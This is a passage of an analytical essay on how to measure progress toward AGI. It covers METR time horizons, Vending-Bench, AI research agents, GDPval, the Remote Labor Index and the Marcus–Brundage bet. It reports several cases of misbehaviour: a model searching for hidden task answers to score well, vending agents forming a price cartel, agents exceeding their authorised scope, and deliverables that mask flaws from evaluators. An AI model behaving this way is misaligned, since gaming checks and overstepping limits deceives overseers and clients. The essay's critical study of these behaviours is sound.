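METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The first follows METR's usual rule, which makes sense for measuring work done, since an agent that steals the answer hasn't done the work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could underestimate the model's ability.

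METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities AI research depends on are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

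Two reanalyses test how reliable the earlier figures are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. The trend is good evidence that agents are improving, but equal steps on the chart don't always represent equal progress, because a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

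### What a longer horizon leaves out

Planning is only one reason a task can take a person hours. Someone who has never programmed a graphics chip might spend most of an eight-hour task reading manuals. A model that learned this material in training could write the program in one go. Its time horizon would rise because of that knowledge, even if its planning were no better.

METR also chooses self-contained, clearly specified tasks with success criteria a computer can check. The agent may have to work out how to reach the goal, but it doesn't have to decide what the goal is or whether the work is good enough. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the situation changes during the work, but scores on these tasks were rising at a similar rate to those on less messy tasks.

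Their examination of failed runs shows that some of the improvement came from better self-direction. A GPT-4 model from 2023 repeated actions that had already failed in 12 of 31 unsuccessful runs, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, and GPT-4 in 8. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for 6 of o1's failures and 4 of GPT-4's. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so these counts don't show that it was worse at planning, but they suggest that agents learned to recover from errors before they learned when to stop.

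Horizons also look much shorter on companies' own work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of fast AI forecasts, uses figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would lead him to expect horizons 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

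Much of this gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. If the companies' figures reflect the time of their own specialists, and those specialists work ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, a gap of only three or four times would remain. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. His comparison is still a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of a specialist's work.

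### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the account balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, and says that even the best models get only a small fraction of this. The $63,000 is not a score that a person achieved by running the machine.

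This tests planning more directly than most of METR's tasks, because the agent gets a goal but no list of steps, and a bad order in March can still cause trouble in June. In the first version, which Andon Labs published in 2025, every model broke down in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered or got sidetracked by matters unrelated to the business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that its stock had arrived, tried to close the business when it couldn't find the goods, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The agents based their plans on false beliefs that they failed to check. A lack of memory doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns, because they did not cluster around the point when the context window filled up.

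More recent models have kept a business going against rivals. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This isn't comparable with the $63,000 figure, because competitors hold down prices and take customers. The agents also began to coordinate prices, though GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed. Nobody had told the agents to form a cartel, so they were choosing some of their own methods, but they were still pursuing a goal set by Andon Labs.

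### Choosing what to work on

AI research is a harder test, because a researcher has to decide which ideas deserve more time and what evidence would settle a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. It had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and computing credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

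The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, and both sets of authors said that these first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse at deciding which ideas to keep. One set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, got some positive results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, arguing that no method of the kind it had been looking for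 could work.

Feedback didn't help much. The agents had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own Codex software to check whether their harness had caused the problems. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for the remaining four. Its paper had most of the same weaknesses, though it found more realistic data.

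Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own approaches, which might have made them less receptive to others. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report that six days was too short. These are good reasons to doubt the exact scores, but they can't explain why an agent with four days left would stop looking for a better idea. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

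In one task from METR's November update, newer models had to design an evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. How bad this is depends on how often the same researchers would approve of a colleague's proposal. But it fits the pattern in the Kirgis study, since even a well-built evaluation is useless if it measures something nobody needs to know.

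The companies' own reports are more favourable and harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If agents completed 60 of 100 such tasks, for example, fewer than 30 of those successes came without help. An intervention might be anything from supplying a password to supplying a new plan, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent's own planning failed. To judge from a success rate how well an agent directs itself, we also need a record of the help it received.

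Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who was leading it. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers were more lenient than experts when judging research quality, though judging who led a project is a different task. If Anthropic's models were equally lenient in both months, they would overstate Claude's share, but that leniency would not explain the increase.

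METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October. Staff said that the research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate and that AI was probably the main cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence of whether models can choose research goals, because an assistant that writes code ten times faster can speed up a project that people direct entirely. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

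### Initiative and judgment

In 2026, agents sometimes took actions that nobody had asked for, including hacking. This shows initiative, and perhaps skill at finding plans, but it is not evidence of good judgment about goals. When GPT-5.6 Sol searched for the hidden answers to METR's tasks, it chose that subgoal itself and pursued it competently, but the search helped it score well without getting the work done. Similarly, a museum assistant that spent the whole £8,000 on sweets might bring in many children, but the curator would not trust it with another budget.

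A test of goal choice therefore needs people who can judge whether the goals were worth pursuing. Testers could give agents and experienced professionals the same broad assignment, budget and deadline, and ask each for a list of priorities. Experts would rate the lists without knowing who wrote them and before seeing any results, so that a lucky outcome didn't raise the rating of a poor choice. Testers would also record every human intervention, and check whether each agent stayed within its authority and asked when the assignment was unclear. In some assignments, the right decision should be to stop early and return the money.

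## Are real work and discovery better milestones than tests?

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested an "employment test" that judges machines by whether they can do people's jobs. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform. His lecture slides list jobs such as convention planner, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *What is AGI?* (2013) considers the test more demanding than the "robot college student test", in which a robot takes university classes and earns a degree.

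The employment test avoids several problems with benchmarks. Nobody has to agree on what intelligence is or how to weigh ten abilities against one another. The tasks come from the economy, so AI researchers can't pick ones that suit their models. Jobs also keep producing situations nobody wrote down in advance, so it is hard to prepare for them by practising on old examples.

But whether a machine gets a job also depends on wages, laws and customers' trust. A pharmacy might have to employ a person to approve prescriptions even if a machine never made a mistake. Machines have also taken over jobs without general intelligence. As Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Remote Labor Index*, the electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it couldn't do the new jobs they moved to. The share of jobs that machines can do therefore depends on which year's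 list of jobs is used. Nilsson's answer was to aim for general systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special machine for each. Without that condition, a factory full of specialised robots would count as progress toward AGI.

His list includes physical jobs, which a system might fail because it lacks good hands. People who define AGI as the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer would leave those jobs out, as do the two best-known benchmarks of paid work.

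### Separate documents and whole projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager prepares a medical equipment quote for a customer. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

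When GDPval launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). A model is level with the professionals when it wins as often as it loses, which with 14% ties means a score of 57% (43% wins plus the ties). GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that level, while Opus 4.1 was below it because it lost more than half of its comparisons. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the gain but not the score.

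The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that people, mostly freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, had already completed. The projects include animating an advertisement, arranging a song and drawing floor plans. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, out of $143,991 for the full set.

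| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators grade | A work product | A whole freelance project |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| Later score | Not given for v2 | 15.8% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved the 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is the highest score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, an earlier figure based on 218 of the 240 projects.

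Some of the rise from 2.5% comes from better conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software, so those changes alone can't have raised scores much. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under nearly the same conditions as Fable 5. The main difference was the budget, which was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

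### Why the two scores are so far apart

The Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by how long they took a professional and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. This is evidence against Brand and Burnham's view that RLI scores are lower than GDPval scores partly because RLI projects take people about four times as long. Skilled people can sometimes transcribe music quickly, but models still can't do it well. Yet models can finish some digital art that takes a person hours. Time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so they describe this kind of work poorly.

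The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Most RLI projects produce something to look at or listen to, and current models are weaker at that. The parts of a project also have to fit together, and in some early attempts a house looked different from one picture to the next. Other work was incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

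Judging this work is also difficult. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from that model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. An evaluator could discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help compare them but not decide whether one had reached a fixed level.

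The human judgments may also be less reliable than they seem. RLI's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time at launch, compared with 71% for GDPval's, but high agreement is likely when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). Mazeika and colleagues also checked every success a second time, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate.

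Neither benchmark tests a whole job. Both give the system everything it needs at the start and accept a single submission, and RLI leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. An AI system could draft every loan agreement for the museum in our earlier example and still be unable to do the registrar's job, which includes finding out why a lender is nervous. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions left out some context. Brand and Burnham expect that people would still plan, delegate and check the work even if AI systems saturated these benchmarks.

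Researchers also disagree about which work to test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP. Their benchmark covers 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately omit government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in early November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was in the lead by the end of the month, despite being poor at software engineering. Choosing fields this way makes sense for predicting revenue, but it leaves out too much for judging progress toward AGI, because evidence of breadth must also cover work that nobody expects to be profitable.

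### How a large gain can shrink

A company that does one part of a job much faster may not produce much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match.

To see how this could happen, suppose each release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 going to writing code and the rest to deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it. If AI lets programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the total to about 77. The team can then make about 30% more releases (100/77 ≈ 1.3). I chose the 36 hours to fit the result, and other explanations are possible. For example, programmers might be writing a lot of code they later throw away.

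Economic output is hard to interpret as a milestone. A small rise in software releases doesn't show that AI is bad at programming, because people may be holding up the other steps needed for a release. A large rise in the amount of code also doesn't show that AI could manage those steps by itself.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Scientific discovery is a more demanding standard than most paid work. Demis Hassabis, who recently stepped down as head of Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, told The Wall Street Journal that the aim was always to build AI and then "use it to understand science". According to Free Press Journal (2026), he has proposed what he calls the Einstein test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed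 in 1915.

Choosing 1911 gives the system a considerable head start. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, though by only half the amount his finished theory gives. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry he needed, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The system would still have to combine these pieces, and Einstein needed four more years and help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann to do that.

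Keeping later knowledge out would be hard. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern preface, and a library may have given a 1920s physics text the wrong date. Developers can also give away the main idea in a question, for example by asking whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime. Even the examples that teach a model to answer questions could contain modern ideas, especially if another language model wrote them.

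Removing everything doubtful would shrink an already limited supply of training text. The closest existing systems include Ranke-4B, a family of language models that a team including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth described in late 2025. The team trained them from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, while leading models train on trillions. The earliest cutoff is 1913, too late for Hassabis's test, because Einstein and Grossmann published a draft of general relativity that year. The models are also small and were built for historical research, not physics. If a model like this failed the Einstein test, we couldn't tell whether it lacked creativity or had just been trained on too little text. Einstein had read far less than any of these models were trained on, so a lack of text wouldn't explain the failure of a system that learned as efficiently as a person.

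A success could be misleading too. If developers ran the system 10,000 times and a physicist picked out the one answer that resembled general relativity, the physicist would have done some of the work. A fairer test would make the system choose one theory and defend it using evidence from before 1911, such as Mercury's orbit.

Even under fair conditions, a pass is much more informative than a failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is general, that a general system would pass 5% of the time, and that a narrow one would pass 0.1% of the time. A pass would raise the chance that the system is general to about 93%, but a failure would lower it only to about 19%. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed, though they all had general intelligence. The test fits Hassabis's own definition of AGI better, since he wants a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain,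 including what Einstein's brain could do.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Researchers don't need to recreate 1911 if they give a system problems that are still open today. In the FrontierMath Erdős trial, GPT-6 Astra attempted 68 open problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. It solved two (3%) within the fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. We could compare the first rate with another model's on the same budget, but a weaker model might match the second with enough extra attempts. Either rate is impressive for problems that mathematicians had left unsolved, though some problems remain open mainly because few people have tried them.

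OpenAI also says that Astra helped solve long-standing mathematical problems. The company's most ambitious claim, the proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, came from a stronger model that it had not released. Outside mathematicians need time to examine the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Even a correct proof from September 2026 could not win the prize before late 2028.

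On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, although a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. We also can't conclude much from the number 722 alone, because a theorem can be new and correct without mattering to anyone, and the count leaves out the problems the model failed to solve.

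In biology, the dispute is about who made the discovery. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Both accounts could be true, since "helped" might mean anything from suggesting the central idea to confirming what the group already suspected. Judging Claude's contribution would require comparing what the group gave it with what it added. A useful experiment would be to give the same model only the published literature and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

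### Successes where a computer can check the answer

The main objection to treating these results as progress toward AGI is that most of them are in mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems, reject the faulty proofs automatically and train the model on the good ones. Work in history, management and diplomacy can't be checked this way. Even in AI research, where experiments give some feedback, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote papers that experts rejected.

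Defenders reply that a model can't have memorised the solution to a problem nobody has solved. This is a strong answer to the suspicion of contamination if the problem really was unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that solved them. The maintainer of the list of Erdős problems had marked them as open because he didn't know of those papers. The Copenhagen dispute raises a similar worry, since a finding can reach a model through a user's message even if it wasn't in the training data.

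Checking can't fully explain how a system finds a new result. There are far too many possible proofs for a system to find a long one by trying them at random, so it must be able to pick out promising steps. But a new result doesn't show that this ability extends beyond mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, work for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize. Its predictions were new and very useful, but AlphaFold was built for one kind of problem and has nothing like general intelligence.

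The freelance projects suggest that the weakness raised in the objection is real. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the early failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when this meant inspecting a building design or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety later found that agents overrated their work and did better when another AI agent critiqued it, so models can supply some of the missing judgment themselves. But even with a critic, Fable 5 failed on 84% of the projects, and the AI judge passed more than twice as many projects by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as people did.

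## How can a milestone be fixed in advance?

Fable 5's 15.8% on freelance projects looks like progress to someone who expected 5% and like a disappointment to someone who expected 50%. We can't say which is right unless they said beforehand what each score would mean. Few people do this, so they end up arguing about what the test was for after each new result.

### Two accusations

Enthusiasts accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by demanding a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. In September 2026 Forrester accused Gary Marcus of this after he called Huang's announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester said Marcus had helped develop one definition of AGI, the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and had then shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet. It added that several of those tasks look more like superintelligence than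 AGI.

The dates don't support the charge of shifting. Marcus published the bet, which is the harder standard, in December 2024, and the ten-ability scale appeared in 2025. A fairer complaint is that someone with two standards can appeal to whichever one a new system hasn't met.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay in Marcus's newsletter, is open to a similar complaint. It reasonably argues that benchmark results, even across many tasks, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. But it also criticises treating observable behaviour as decisive. If no behaviour could settle the question, no test result could ever count against the sceptics, and they would need to say what other evidence would change their minds.

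Sceptics reply that enthusiasts announce success on tests that never meant what the enthusiasts claim. Johnson told Information Age that the hype around Astra "moves far too quickly from performance on particular tests" to claims about an AGI era.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of both charges because its designers said what a high score would mean while the best models were still below 1%. Semafor reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise would be real progress. He also said that the games require the ingredients of human intelligence "at a very small scale". A near-perfect score would therefore be a step in the right direction, "but you cannot say this is human level", according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. ARC Prize kept to this interpretation in September, when it called Astra's result meaningful progress and declined to call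 it AGI. The foundation changed two rules after launch, lowering the human baseline in April and later accepting the Provider Adapter, but both changes made high scores easier to get.

So the charge of moving the goalposts is weak here, and the sceptics' reply mostly holds. Brockman's claim that the benchmark "is now saturated", quoted in Information Age, is fair for one harness, but the designers had warned that saturation wouldn't prove AGI. The message at launch was less clear. Qoshe's *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026) partly reproduces a Fast Company article from that time, in which the reporter wrote that a high score could serve as evidence of AGI. Semafor reported that the foundation said the test would warn when true AGI arrives, and readers could easily take a high score as that warning.

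The designers' predictions were less accurate than their interpretation. ARC Prize admits it expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI systems, even once the systems could finish the games. Chollet blamed the models' failures on "the way the entire paradigm works", yet within six months a model from a leading laboratory had nearly saturated the test. He had specified that a system should solve the games without training on millions of similar ones, but outsiders can't check whether Astra met that condition.

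Lukas Donkers, a game developer on the project, also said what failure would mean. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he said that as long as the benchmark was unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. But he didn't mention a harness. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so his rule counts against Astra if the first score is used and doesn't apply if the second is.

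### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage published a bet with much more detailed terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses.

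At these odds, a bettor in Brundage's position would need a chance of winning above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, to expect a profit. In early 2025, the 54 participants in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance. However, both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The loser gives up only the choice of charity, so the odds are weaker evidence of what either man believes.

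In a September 2026 post, which gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. The judges haven't ruled on any of them, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others:

| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Unproven |
| Do the same for a new novel | Unproven, though forecasters in early 2025 gave it a 99% chance before 2030 |
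| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without made-up facts | Unproven; GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding made-up facts in 2025 |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly shown by Astra on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are very simple |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Unproven |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unproven; SWE-bench tests repairs to existing programs |
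| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Unproven |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Unproven |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Unproven; mathematicians still have to check the Navier–Stokes proof |
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Possibly close, since OpenAI's unreleased model has produced many Lean proofs of its own results |

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require experts, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Brundage would therefore lose the bet if a system could do only the first six. Forrester is right that the bet requires more than AGI usually means, so a loss for Brundage would be weak evidence that AGI hasn't arrived.

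In the comments below Marcus and Brundage's terms, readers found other faults. One pointed out that the bet doesn't require repeated success, so a single brief without invented cases might be enough. Another said that 10,000 lines of code could be an operating system's core or something far simpler. The terms specify the number of successes needed only for the proof task, which requires 20 successes on 20 papers. They also rule out "10 completely separate systems" but don't specify whether five would be acceptable.

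The judges have broad discretion to resolve such questions. This helps when a film is deliberately ambiguous, but it also lets people whom Marcus and Brundage had not named when they made the bet decide much of what the milestone requires.

### Criteria that age, and a contract

Metaculus also has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one asks for a single system that can do four things:

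- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score 90% on a set of Winograd problems, which require common sense to tell what a word refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one set of Winograd problems and reached about the 89th percentile in SAT mathematics. The SAT result appears to meet the criterion, but the criterion also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and nobody can confirm that for a model trained on much of the web. The Loebner contest has since stopped running, so someone would have to guess what would have won it. Laboratories have little commercial reason to play Montezuma's Revenge, so the question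 could stay open because nobody tries. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by telling their judges to count a task as achieved if it was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no existing system had attempted it.

The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assemble a detailed model car, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems. It must also average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject. Leading models have passed the 90% average. But researchers who checked a sample of MMLU's virology questions found errors in 57% of them, so even a virologist who knew every correct answer might not reach 75%. Assembling the car requires robot hands, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

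OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason to be precise, because money depended on their definition. Under their original arrangement, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Press reports in 2024 described a threshold for AGI of about $100 billion in profits, which a company could reach by selling many narrow products. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to cover models developed after AGI, so less depended on the verdict. The panel was an improvement on letting an interested party decide, but the announcement didn't say what test the experts would use.

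### A milestone that nobody can test

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a different kind of milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, chips, power stations and robots that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, so the milestone makes clear a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

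This milestone would also be very hard to reach by practising for a test, because the systems would have to mine quartz, make chips, repair the power grid and eventually invent new technology. But observers couldn't test for it directly, and would have to infer the answer from how much work people still did. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the systems could replace the last human workers.

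The milestone also depends on what people have built. If people still maintained power stations by hand, a system capable of maintaining them might miss the milestone for lack of robots. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, since she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. She wants to forecast whether AI could take over the world, and physical machinery matters for that. But the dependence is a drawback when judging how capable one system is.

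### Rules for a sound milestone

A milestone for AGI should apply to one named system, which its developer may not change between tasks. Otherwise, one system could get credit for another's work, as in the AGI Society's warning about crediting Astra with another model's proof. The system should still be free to keep notes or adjust its own weights, because it couldn't learn anything lasting without doing so.

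Testers should write the tasks after training ends. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that even carefully built static tests can lose their value once training data targets them. In July 2026, coding agents running GPT-5.6 Sol came close to saturating the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) recommended testing the agents on hidden games before concluding that they had nearly solved the benchmark. Each task also needs an altered version in which the obvious procedure no longer works, to catch a system that has learned only that procedure.

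A milestone should also specify the harness and budget. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the description, images and permitted actions as part of the test, so changing any of them creates a different test. Even with the harness fixed, Astra's Standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across six reasoning-effort settings. ARC Prize published all the results, but a less careful tester could report only the highest score.

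The human baseline needs the same detail, including who the people were, which tools they had and how many gave up. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run its own code. It warned against comparing those results with the results of its human testers, who had no such tools.

Someone other than the developer should do the scoring. Constantin reported that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch. OpenAI also designed the test behind its claim that Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside scorer would make the results easier to trust, though neither fact shows dishonesty.

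Finally, both sides should write down what they would conclude from a pass and from a failure before anyone sees the results. The test is not worth running if neither outcome would change anyone's mind.

### How many tasks are enough?

A failure rate of 0% means little without the number of attempts. If a system fails a fraction *f* of all tasks of some kind, its chance of passing 30 random ones in a row is (1 − f)³⁰. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

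(1 − f)³⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A system that passes 30 of 30 tasks could still have a failure rate of about one in ten. For larger numbers of tasks, the possible failure rate after a perfect score is roughly three divided by the number of tasks.

| Perfect record | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
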